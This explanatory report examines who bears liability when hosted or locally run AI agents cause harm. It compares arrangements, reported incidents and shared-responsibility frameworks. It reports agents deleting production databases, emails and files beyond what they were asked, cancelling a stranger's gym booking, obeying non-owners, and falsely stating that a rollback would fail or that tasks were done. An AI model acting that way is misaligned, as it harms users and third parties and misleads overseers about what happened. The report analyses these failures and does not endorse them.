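# Who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm: agents in a provider's cloud and agents on a user's machine

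## What separates a hosted agent from one that runs on the user's machine?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands or placing orders, to reach a goal a person has set. Some agents run on servers their provider operates, some run on the user's computer, and many run partly on each. Where an agent runs affects who bears the loss when it deletes data, spends money or breaks into a system, because it affects who could have stopped the agent, whose contract applies and who holds the records.

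A chatbot produces text and leaves the user to act on it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) contrasts drafting an email, which the user decides whether to send, with booking the cheapest flight to a conference, where an agent may compare airlines, enter the payment details and finish the booking with no further human input. Yao also describes a case from a March 2026 *New York Times* report, in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and went to sleep. By morning the agent had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

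### The parts of an agent

An agent has four parts, which may come from four different suppliers. The model is the trained AI system that reads the situation and picks the next step. The harness is the program that gives the model tools, passes on its commands and enforces permissions. (Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents and liability, calls this layer "scaffolding".) Tools and credentials are the functions the model can call, such as a command line or a payment service, and the passwords and keys that give those functions access to somebody's account. The environment is whatever the agent's actions change, such as a folder, a database, a mailbox or, with an AI browser like Perplexity's Comet, another company's website.

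A model cannot delete a folder by itself. It writes a request for the deletion, the harness checks the request against its permissions and runs the command, and the model uses the result to pick the next step. If an agent deletes a folder it should have kept, the model may have picked a bad step, but the harness also allowed it, and the credentials may have given more access than the task needed.

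### Four arrangements

A hosted agent's model, harness and working environment all run on the provider's servers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way in its cloud sessions. Anthropic copies the user's code from the code-hosting site GitHub onto an isolated virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. The agent edits and tests the copy there, then sends its changes back to GitHub as a separate branch for the user to review.

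When Claude Code is installed on a laptop, it is a local agent with a remote model. The harness acts on the user's machine, while the model that directs it runs on the provider's servers. Claude Code is convenient for comparing local and hosted agents because Anthropic tells users that it "behaves the same everywhere" and that the differences are where the session runs and whether the user's configuration is available.

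A fully local agent runs both its harness and its model on the user's machine. The model has to be open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can send messages and run commands for its owner, can run this way. According to OpenClaw's *Local models*, the software can download and manage a suitable model, and the smallest of its ready-made set-ups needs 8 GiB of memory. *Local models* also warns that a model that answers a short prompt may still fail at an agent's task, and that local models lack hosted providers' safety filters.

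Finally, a self-hosted agent is one that the user installs and runs on a server rented from a cloud company. OpenClaw's *Hetzner* explains how to do this with the German cloud company Hetzner. The user needs full administrator access to the server, a firewall and credentials for a model, which is often hosted by a second company. The term "self-hosted" therefore overstates how much the user hosts. DigitalOcean's *OpenClaw* (2026) advertises the agent as running "entirely on your infrastructure", although the server is DigitalOcean's.

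### What "local" leaves out

An agent described as "local" may still rely on a model running on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *Data usage* states that Claude Code "runs locally" but also that it sends data over the network, including every prompt and model output. Suppose a user asks the installed agent to fix a bug. The harness on the user's laptop reads the relevant files and sends their contents to Anthropic's servers as part of a prompt. The model there replies with an edit or a command, which the harness carries out on the laptop. A command generated in a data centre can therefore delete the wrong folder on the user's disk. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works the same way when a user installs it and keeps the default model.

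An agent that runs on the user's machine can also look like a hosted one. Claude Code's Remote Control feature lets a user steer it from a phone or a browser tab, much as in a cloud session, but Anthropic says that all execution happens on the user's machine.

Some set-ups fit none of the four arrangements cleanly. Business customers can run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own machines, in what Anthropic calls a self-hosted environment (still in beta). The code, secrets and files stay with the customer. Anthropic runs the interface and the queue that assigns work, stores a transcript, and by default runs the model. A customer that sends its model requests to Amazon's cloud instead still streams the whole conversation to Anthropic. OpenClaw can change arrangement in the middle of a task. A user can name a hosted model as first choice and a local one as fallback, and the software switches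 between them, turn by turn, when the hosted provider returns an error. There may then be no single answer to where "the agent" ran, so it is usually more useful to ask whose computer ran the model that produced the instruction for the harmful action and whose computer carried it out.

### Who controls what

Users of a hosted agent can choose only from the models the provider offers, if it offers a choice. Anthropic lets them switch models within a cloud session, whereas OpenAI's *Codex Models*, written when GPT-5.5 was the company's newest model, said that users could not change the default model for cloud tasks. Users running Codex on their own machines could pick any listed model or connect the harness to another company's model. A user who chooses a remote model still has limited control over it, because only the company that runs it can retrain, filter or withdraw it. A downloaded model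 stays the same until the user replaces it, so its maker cannot fix it remotely.

Control over harness updates also varies. The provider updates a hosted harness. On a laptop, Anthropic updates standard installations of Claude Code automatically in the background, though the user can delay the updates or turn them off, and copies installed through a package manager such as Homebrew normally wait for the user to act. OpenClaw's *Automatic updates* describes an updater that is off until the owner enables it. A fix for a dangerous bug can therefore reach hosted users in their next session, but by default it reaches an OpenClaw server only when the owner installs it.

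Users have the most control over permissions in all four arrangements, but a hosting provider can set the outer limits. In a Claude Code cloud session, the user can make the agent wait for approval of a plan, let it edit without stopping, or have an automatic classifier review its actions. Anthropic does not offer the mode that bypasses permissions there. The user or an administrator also chooses which internet domains the session can reach, from none to all. The user cannot lift other restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the user's real GitHub credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and the agent can push changes only to the branch it is working on.

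A user who runs an agent on their own laptop sets the outer limits on what it can do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of protection for an installed Codex: a sandbox, which by default blocks network access and confines changes to the working folder, and an approval policy, which decides when the agent must ask first. One command-line option switches off both. Its full name begins with "dangerously-bypass" and its short name is "yolo", so a user who types it can't easily claim to have been unaware of the risk. In a business, administrators can set restrictions that override an employee's own settings, and "the user" then means the firm more than the employee. A fully local agent also runs without the provider's filters, so the only restrictions are those the user sets up. The owner of a self-hosted agent must also secure the server, and OpenClaw advises keeping personal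 browser and password-manager profiles off a server that a company shares.

Both the provider and the user can observe a hosted agent. The conversation and working files are on the provider's machines, and Anthropic routes outbound traffic through a proxy that records the hostnames the session requests. The user sees the conversation and a list of changes. Until the agent pushes its work, that list omits changes made by commands it ran. When the agent runs locally but the model is remote, the provider receives the prompts and outputs, and the harness keeps a transcript on the user's disk for 30 days by default. The provider doesn't automatically learn anything else, such as whether a deleted folder was the only copy. If the model also runs on the user's machine, only the user can see what the agent does, unless it contacts an outside service.

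Who can stop an agent depends on where it runs. Anthropic designed Claude Code cloud sessions to continue until the current task is finished, even if the user closes the browser tab. The user can still interrupt the session from another device, and the provider can shut down the machine. With a local harness, the user can end the program, but the provider can only stop responding to its requests. That prevents the agent's next step but doesn't stop a command already running. An agent on a rented server keeps running when the user's laptop is shut, though the cloud company can shut down the server. No outside company can stop a fully local agent.

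Hosted and local agents differ most in how easily the damage they do can be undone. A hosted coding agent works on a copy of the user's code, so if it ruins a folder on its virtual machine, the original on GitHub is intact. If the session sits idle, Anthropic reclaims the machine, and when the user reopens the session, it restores the conversation but not background work that was still running. Replacing the virtual machine doesn't undo what the agent has done outside it. For example, a cloud session with automatic fixes switched on can post replies on GitHub from the user's account, and Anthropic warns that such a comment can trigger other software, including software that deploys infrastructure.

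On a laptop, the agent usually works on the user's original files, and recovery depends on the user's backups or version history. OpenAI recommends giving Codex read-only access to folders without version control, and Codex's default sandbox stops the agent from writing to the directory that holds a project's version history. People who rent servers also have to arrange their own backups.

| | Hosted agent | Local agent with a remote model | Fully local agent | Self-hosted agent using a remote model |
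|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Claude Code cloud session | Claude Code or Codex on a laptop | OpenClaw with a downloaded model | OpenClaw on a Hetzner server |
| Change the model | Provider; user may get a menu | User chooses; provider controls the model itself | User | User chooses; model company controls the model itself |
| Update the harness | Provider | Often the provider by default; user can refuse | User | User |
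| Set permissions | User, within the provider's limits | User, who can remove nearly all of them | User | User, who also secures the server |
| See the actions | Provider and user | User; provider sees what passes through the model | User | User; model company sees what passes through the model |
| Stop the agent | User or provider | User; provider can cut off the model | User | User; cloud company can stop the server, model company can cut off the model |
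| Restore the data | User, from the original, if the agent changed only a copy | User, from backups or version history | User, from backups or version history | User, from backups or version history |

Cloud companies publish tables that divide security tasks between themselves and their customers, but a table of who can do each task does not determine who must pay for the resulting harm if nobody does it.

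### Who might have to pay, and to whom

An injured person may be able to sue up to five kinds of defendant: the company that made the model, the maker of the agent (in practice, the harness), the cloud company whose server it ran on, a business that used the agent, or a private individual who did. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists similar parties and notes that responsibility can be divided among them. In a Claude Code cloud session, Anthropic supplies the model, the harness and the virtual machine. When a user runs OpenClaw on a Hetzner server with a hosted model, these come from three separate organisations, and the user connects them. The EU's AI Act calls the business user a "deployer", meaning someone who uses an AI system under their own authority in professional activity.

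*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model's developer knows its limitations and failure modes but not how people will use it, while users know their own purposes but may not know the failure modes. Moving the agent from a server to a laptop does little to change this, but it does change who controls the agent. The argument for holding a provider responsible looks stronger when the provider could have blocked the action, even though the user still chose the task.

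Control also depends on the agent's autonomy, which is separate from where it runs. Interface proposes shifting liability from users towards developers as agents become more autonomous and users lose effective control. But a user who switches off every approval on a laptop agent makes it more autonomous than a hosted agent that waits for its plan to be approved. A rule based on autonomy alone would have to account for that choice.

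The victim may be the user, who loses files or money, or a third party, who has no contract with either the provider or the user. Axios reports an Australian case in which an agent, asked to get its user into a full fitness class, allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person, a third party, from the class.

The distinction matters because a contract governs what the user and provider owe each other and may limit what the provider has to pay. A third party generally has to rely on tort law, which compensates people for harm without needing a contract. Under negligence, the most general tort, the injured person normally has to prove that the defendant caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability doesn't require proof that the defendant was careless. Regulation sets duties in advance, and public authorities can enforce them, often with fines, even if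 no one has been harmed.

There is still disagreement over whether AI companies should face strict liability or be liable only for negligence. Yao notes that a California law, AB 316, already prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a standalone defence, that the system acted autonomously.

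## What has happened when agents caused damage, and who bore the loss?

Most public accounts of damage by AI agents come from the people who suffered it, often in posts written within days, and from the companies' replies. In the two best-known deletion cases, the users got their data back because the hosting company could still recover it. The users and, in one case, their customers still bore most of the loss from the disruption.

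### PocketOS: a local agent that deleted data in the cloud

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its model, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depended on. This was a local agent with a remote model, but the database was on the servers of Railway, a cloud company. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

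According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which is a unit of storage. It needed a token to do this, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control Railway's service, and Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

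The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing some of Crane's newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

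Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. Cursor advertised guardrails that can stop destructive commands, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules, but neither prevented the deletion. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, which he presents as a written confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model generated it afterwards, as it would any other text.

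Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. Crane similarly argued that rules in a prompt are only advice, and that the API and the token system have to enforce the limits.

Railway responded in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and accepted part of the criticism. The token had access to the whole account, the broadest of four levels. Crane had written that customers couldn't limit a token to one environment or resource, but Railway replied that it already offered tokens limited to a single project or environment. So PocketOS could have chosen a safer token, although Railway conceded that its set-up process hadn't made the right choice obvious. Railway also acknowledged that its product was inconsistent, because users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion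 made through the dashboard, while one made through the API took effect at once.

Railway had recovered the database by 27 April. It said that it keeps offsite disaster backups whether or not a customer sets up any, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that the restoration was apparently complete, and that neither Cursor nor Anthropic seemed to have made a statement. On 1 May, Railway extended the 48-hour undo to deletions through the API (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

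Railway repaired the damage, although it had supplied neither the model nor the harness. PocketOS and the rental companies bore a weekend of disruption, and Railway's statement didn't offer them any money for it. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he posted. The rental companies were in a weaker position than he was because they were PocketOS's customers and had no contract with the suppliers it had chosen.

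### Replit: one company for everything

In the main hosted case, the user had only one company to deal with. Replit lets people build and run software in a web browser. Its agent, the user's project and the project's database all sit on Replit's service, although Replit buys models from other companies. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application there and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the production database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

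Lemkin asked about restoring the data, and the agent's answer was that a rollback wouldn't work. He tried one anyway and got the data back. If he had relied on that answer, he might have given up on records that Replit could still restore.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X within days. He called the deletion unacceptable, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on a test version couldn't damage the live one. Lemkin had run up more than $600 in charges beyond his monthly subscription in the first few days of the project. A refund returns at most what the customer paid for the service, so it doesn't cover lost time, and it would have done little to make up for the loss of the database if the rollback had failed.

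Replit could restore the data, return the money and change the product without needing another supplier's agreement. In the PocketOS case, those decisions were up to at least two companies, and only Railway is known to have acted.

### Files and email on the user's own machine

Users of local agents have had less help. *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, records that OpenClaw deleted users' emails and hard-drive data, although the users had not intended it. The best-known of these users is Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox, suggest what to delete or archive, and wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox.

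Yue's real inbox was much larger. By her account, the software had to compress the conversation to fit the model's limits, and her instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting emails. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but that had no effect, and she had to run to the Mac mini hosting it to end the program. Yue publicly called it a "rookie mistake". OpenClaw is free, so there was no subscription fee to refund.

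Agents made by large companies can also cause damage. In late 2025, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported that it had wiped an entire drive on his computer when he asked it to clear a project's temporary files. He was using a mode that runs commands without asking for the user's approval. Google told *The Register*, a technology news site, that it was investigating.

In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. Readers on Reddit mostly blamed the developer. The evidence is weaker than for PocketOS, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says only that the agent "allegedly" deleted the files.

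These users lost data under permissions they had chosen, which is a reason to leave the loss with them. Doing so seems fairer for someone who switched off every approval than for Yue, who had told the agent to wait.

### When somebody else loses out

The Australian fitness-class case is the clearest example of harm to a third party. *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* (Tidy, 2026) reports that it happened in April 2026 and came to light in August. Andrew Bird, from Melbourne, was using OpenClaw through WhatsApp, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and asked it to book him into Pilates classes. The agent bypassed the gym's rules and booked classes months in advance.

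Bird then asked whether it could also move him up the waiting list for a class. The gym's booking system didn't check that the person cancelling a reservation had made it. The agent tried cancelling the place of whoever was first on the list, and it worked, moving Bird from fourth to third. He asked the agent to reverse the change, but it couldn't. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* adds that he used the agent to write and send an email warning the booking software's supplier about the flaw.

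Willison (2026) describes OpenClaw as running on the user's own device, though Bird could have run his copy on a rented server. Either way, he controlled the harness and the model was remote. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that any harness could have done the same and that the latest models from the leading laboratories would usually refuse. His answer implies that the model was mainly at fault. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio divided the blame among the goal Bird set, the agent's autonomy and the booking system's lack of checks.

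The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, responded by advising individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review and approve what they do. It advised organisations that run online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. It also noted that Bird hadn't explicitly approved the removal. Bird says he never intended to cancel anyone's place. But a person who asks to move up a waiting list is asking to get ahead of somebody, and a court would have to decide how much of the result Bird should have foreseen.

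The story rests largely on Bird's own account. He runs a company that makes AI products, which made some readers sceptical, and he has since deleted the blog post that first described the incident. If it happened as he described, the displaced customer lost a place on a waiting list, and nobody appears to have restored it. That is a small loss, but the customer had no say in the choices that led to it and would have struggled to find out who caused it.

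In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing. In those cases the provider was also the user, so it couldn't blame a customer's choice of task or permissions.

### An experiment with self-hosted agents

None of these incidents clearly involved a self-hosted agent, but an experiment did. Shapira, Wendler, Yen and colleagues set up OpenClaw agents on rented virtual machines for *Agents of Chaos* (2026). The agents had email accounts, storage, lasting memory, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes normally and sometimes trying to make them fail.

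The paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information, ran destructive commands and consumed computing resources without limit. In one case, a person who wasn't the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret, then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it reset its entire local mail set-up, but the email remained on the mail company's server. In another case, a researcher used the owner's display name in a new Discord channel and told the agent to delete its own files, which it did.

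The study was exploratory. Shapira and colleagues chose cases to show what can go wrong, and they also describe attacks that failed, so eleven cases in two weeks isn't a failure rate. The study adds examples of harm in which the person giving the instruction was neither the provider nor the user. When a stranger persuades an agent to wipe its owner's mail set-up, the owner suffers the loss, but it isn't clear how much blame belongs to the stranger, to the owner who let strangers contact the agent, or to the makers of the harness and the model. The researchers raise the question of responsibility but don't answer it.

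They also found that agents sometimes reported a task as complete when the state of the machine showed it was not. Similarly, Lemkin's agent said a rollback would not work, but it did. After an incident, the company that holds the data is a better source than the agent on what data remains.

### Backups and publicity

Recovery depended heavily on who held another copy of the data. PocketOS's agent ran locally, but the company's data was in the cloud, and the cloud company could restore it. Where the data is stored can therefore matter more for recovery than where the agent runs. If the lost data was on a laptop, the user may have only their own backups.

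A cloud or a server doesn't guarantee recovery either. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse case, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season, destroying months of work and leaving the makers unable to air it.

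Publicity probably helped too. Crane notified Railway's chief executive publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and his later post spread widely. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had lost a volume and asked on the company's support forum for any surviving copy. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Whatever deleted that volume, the reply is hard to reconcile with Railway's later statement that it keeps disaster backups for everyone.

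A viral complaint may have prompted a recovery effort that an ordinary support request did not. But the two deletions may have differed technically, and Crane himself waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. Two cases aren't enough to establish whether publicity made the difference.

The evidence that publicity gets users money is weaker. Replit and Railway both changed their products within days of a public complaint, but the only refund in these cases went to Lemkin, a customer with a large audience, and came from a chief executive responding to him. Such refunds are goodwill gestures, and a user without an audience may have to rely on a contract that caps what the provider owes. Publicity helped the displaced gym customer even less, because it came four months late and led only to official advice to the public.

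A handful of publicised cases can't show how often agents cause damage, or whether local agents cause more of it than hosted ones. People post about a lost database but not about sessions in which nothing went wrong, and a company that restores a customer's files may never appear in the news. There are also no matching figures for how much people use local and hosted agents. The cases are better evidence of how damage happens and who can repair it.

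### No rulings yet

No court appears to have ruled on who must pay in any of these incidents. The AI lawsuits that Axios lists concern other harms, such as deaths that families link to ChatGPT and health insurers' refusals to pay for care. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) wrote in August that nobody could yet say who is liable when an agent breaks into a company without a human telling it to.

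According to Axios, more than a dozen US state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its testing incident, which affected the AI company Hugging Face. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, said in September that he would resist treating AI tools as if they were people. But Brinsa points out that no rule or court decision yet supports that position.

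Until a court decides such a case, losses tend to stay where they fall unless a company volunteers to help.

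## How do shared-responsibility models divide the work?

When businesses first moved their software onto other companies' servers, each side could assume that the other was looking after security. The cloud industry responded with the shared-responsibility model, a published table that assigns each security task to the cloud provider, the customer or both. Several organisations have written similar schemes for AI agents. These help establish who should prevent an accident, but most contain little about agents that run on a user's own machine.

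### The cloud original

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides security work with its customers under its *Shared Responsibility Model*. AWS protects the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services, which it calls security "of" the cloud. Customers protect what they put in the cloud, which AWS calls security "in" the cloud.

The division of work depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual server has to update its operating system, maintain any software installed on it and configure the firewall. If the customer uses a managed storage or database service, AWS runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer mainly manages its data and decides who can access it. With finished software, such as web-based email, the customer is responsible for even less.

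In Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*, the case closest to a local agent is a customer that runs everything on its own premises. That customer is responsible for "the whole stack", from the hardware to the data. Customers remain responsible for their data, devices, accounts and access in every arrangement, even when they use finished software. Microsoft says organisations with their own data centres often leave security tasks undone because they lack the resources. Microsoft benefits from this claim because it sells cloud services, but the claim is plausible, and a person with an agent on a laptop usually has fewer resources than a company with a data centre.

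*Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained* (Pik, 2026) describes a typical customer failure. In June 2017, Deep Root Analytics exposed 198 million American voter records through a misconfigured storage area on AWS. AWS's infrastructure was working and access controls were available, but Deep Root hadn't turned them on. Under the shared-responsibility model, Deep Root was clearly responsible because the mistake was in a setting it could see and change.

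### Schemes for agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, has the most detailed scheme. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is a spreadsheet of control objectives, which are security goals that somebody has to meet, divided among five roles:

- the model provider, which trains the model
- the orchestrated service provider, which runs the platform connecting models to a business's systems
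- the application provider, which builds the product people use
- the cloud service provider, which supplies the servers
- the AI customer, which uses the result

One company can hold several roles, as Anthropic does in a Claude Code cloud session. The matrix has grown from 243 objectives to 247. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that the new version has a section on model security, which includes protecting a model's trained parameters from theft or tampering.

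The matrix was designed for AI services in general. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), published in June, adapts it to agents. It maps the existing assignments onto ten layers of an agent system, which a companion paper, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), groups into three domains, from infrastructure up to governance. Agent 3SRM also introduces an "Agent Owner", who has "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". An owner can hire others to do the work but stays accountable for the result. The model also traces accountability when one agent passes work to another. The alliance describes the underlying matrix as a framework for "cloud-based AI systems", so it covers an agent running entirely on a laptop only marginally, if at all.

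The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides an AI system into five layers (business use, information, application, platform and model) and aims to give every component exactly one accountable party. Its main table has four columns: finished AI software such as ChatGPT, a managed platform for building AI applications, a platform for building agents, and rented infrastructure. The customer's share of responsibility grows from the first column to the last. The table has no column for the user's own machine. The closest is rented infrastructure, where the customer runs the model and looks after the operating system, guardrails and monitoring.

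The main table breaks the rule of one accountable party. Under rented infrastructure, it labels every layer both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", although the legend makes the customer fully accountable for anything customer-owned. The detailed tables in the appendix are clearer, but a customer or provider who read only the summary could easily think the other was responsible.

CoSAI also divides accountability according to the agent's autonomy. When a person starts each action, the user is accountable. When the agent carries out approved plans or works under supervision, accountability for its behaviour shifts to the application developer, who has to build the approval steps or limits. When the agent works mostly alone, the developer shares accountability with the agent platform's supplier, while the organisation using the agent still sets its boundaries. This resembles Interface's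 liability proposal and has the same difficulty with users who switch off every approval.

The division for AWS Security Agent, a hosted agent that tests customers' applications for weaknesses, is simpler because AWS supplies the whole agent. AWS protects the infrastructure, the AI models and the testing agents. Customers manage access, protect the material they supply, choose which applications the service monitors and act on its findings. Neither list mentions damage the agent might do to an application while testing it.

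Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment can undermine a well-trained model, and that security depends on "choices made by every party involved". It doesn't assign each of these four parts to an owner. Pik, whose company Backslash sells security products for the harness, tools and environment, reads it as making the model provider responsible for the model and the organisation that deploys the agent responsible for the other three parts. His reading fits a business that builds its own agent on Anthropic's model, but not a Claude Code cloud session, where Anthropic supplies more than the model.

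OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for businesses, gives the clearest treatment of local agents. If the harness runs on a business's own device, the business controls the environment where commands run, while the model provider runs the model and handles the data sent to it. If a provider operates both the platform and the harness, the provider often becomes responsible for securing the service and isolating customers from one another. The business still decides what the agent can reach and when it needs approval. OpenAI adds that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome". OpenAI has an interest in this view because it might otherwise be held responsible itself, and the guide doesn't settle who is legally responsible.

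### Who should prevent an unwanted deletion?

CoSAI's tables have no row for stopping an agent from deleting data it wasn't asked to delete. Preventing that takes several smaller jobs, and who does them depends on where the agent runs.

In a Claude Code cloud session, Anthropic handles most of the work. It trains the model on ambiguous situations, rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming, and runs the harness and the isolated virtual machine. The user sets the permissions and chooses any outside services the agent can use. Connectors link the agent to other companies' services. Anthropic reviews connectors before listing them in its directory, but it doesn't audit their security or manage the servers behind them. The isolated virtual machine offers no protection if the agent deletes records from a live database through a connector.

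When the user installs Claude Code on a laptop, Anthropic still trains the model and writes the harness, but the machine is the user's. Anthropic's documentation makes the user responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. The mode determines how much the user reviews. In Manual mode, the harness prompts the user before running a command that could modify the system. Accept Edits mode automatically approves file edits and commands that delete files in the working folder. Anthropic documents this, but a user could reasonably not expect a mode with that name to approve deletions.

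The effect of location is clearest when businesses run cloud sessions on their own machines. Anthropic tells these businesses that they are now responsible for isolation, network access and the credentials for their code. They take on this work even if the model and the task stay the same.

With a fully local agent, such as OpenClaw running a downloaded model, the model's maker has trained the model, and OpenClaw's developers have written the harness and chosen its defaults. The user is responsible for nearly everything else. In the closest column of CoSAI's table, the customer has to obtain the model, deploy it and make it safe. OpenClaw's defaults for an installation with a single trusted owner let the agent run commands on the host machine without asking, so an owner who wants a check before deletions has to switch it on.

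| Job | Hosted agent (Claude Code cloud session) | Local agent with a remote model (Claude Code on a laptop) | Fully local agent (OpenClaw with a downloaded model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model not to delete unasked | Anthropic | Anthropic | Model's maker, before release; user chooses the model |
| Build a check on deletions | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenClaw's developers |
| Choose when the check applies | User, within Anthropic's limits | User | User |
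| Isolate the agent from other data | Anthropic | User, who can turn on a sandbox | User |
| Limit access to outside services | User, with some limits set by Anthropic | User | User |
| Keep another copy of the data | User | User | User |

When the harness runs on a user's laptop instead of in the provider's cloud, the main job the user takes on is isolation. If the model runs there too, the user also becomes responsible for choosing a safe model and filtering its output. The user is responsible for backups in every case, which fits Microsoft's rule that customers always keep responsibility for their data.

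A task can also be assigned to someone who is unlikely to do it well. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code users sometimes tune out repeated permission requests, so making the user the reviewer gives weaker protection than the tables suggest. Pik goes further and says users approve requests without reading them, citing Anthropic's finding that they approve 93%. The figure doesn't show that, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

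### Tasks that nobody has

The shared-responsibility models for agents leave out the company whose system the agent changes. CoSAI has roles for those who build, supply, host, govern or use AI, but Railway, which hosted the database that PocketOS's agent deleted, did none of these for the agent. OpenAI advises businesses to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. In this case that meant Railway's API, where Railway later added its 48-hour undo. An ordinary cloud model would cover Railway's relationship with PocketOS, but under it, the deletion would probably have counted as a valid request from the customer's own account.

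Another gap is harm that an agent causes when nobody is attacking it. Citing an analysis by Ilya Kabanov, Pik reports that six US federal standards and frameworks exclude such harm. All seven example incidents in the government's guide to incident response begin with an attacker. Agents deleted PocketOS's database, Jason Lemkin's records and Summer Yue's emails without an attacker being involved, and a company that follows the guide closely might have no procedure for such accidents.

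Private users also lack the staff these schemes assume. In an example from CoSAI, an "incident commander" halts an unsafe agent within ten seconds, and the head of security or another executive orders an emergency shutdown. Yue had to run to her Mac mini and stop the agent herself.

The tables divide work between suppliers and customers, so they leave out third parties. If an agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking, the Agent Owner would presumably be accountable under the Cloud Security Alliance's model, but being accountable for security doesn't oblige the owner to find or compensate that person.

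### What vendors count as a security failure

Security teams generally use "vulnerability" to mean a flaw that lets someone past a boundary, such as a login or a sandbox. An agent that misuses access it already has may not cross any boundary. Under this definition, many failures of local agents don't count as vulnerabilities, however much damage they do.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* applies the definition strictly. Its developers take no action on reports that involve only prompt injection, in which text planted in material an agent reads leads it to follow someone else's instructions. A report must also show that somebody got past a policy, a login or a sandbox. The developers also regard running commands without approval, the default for a single trusted owner, as a deliberate design choice and not a vulnerability in itself. Owners should assume that others can manipulate the model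 and should limit the damage it could do.

Elsewhere, OpenClaw states that "Nothing is out of scope" for its security programme. This is compatible with its trust model if the programme accepts reports about every component and uses the trust model to decide which ones describe a flaw. But an owner who had read only "Nothing is out of scope" would expect more help than the developers offer.

Google made similar distinctions for Antigravity. Willison quotes a researcher who said Google had classed a report about the tool as "intended behavior". Google also listed some harmful results of prompt injection as known issues it was working on, which made further reports of them ineligible for rewards. Google can still fix a problem without paying for reports of it, so this isn't a denial of responsibility. By contrast, TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes a reward programme for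 Google's AI products in which attacks that change a victim's account or data are the most serious category. Reports of the same kind of damage can therefore earn a large reward for one product and none for another.

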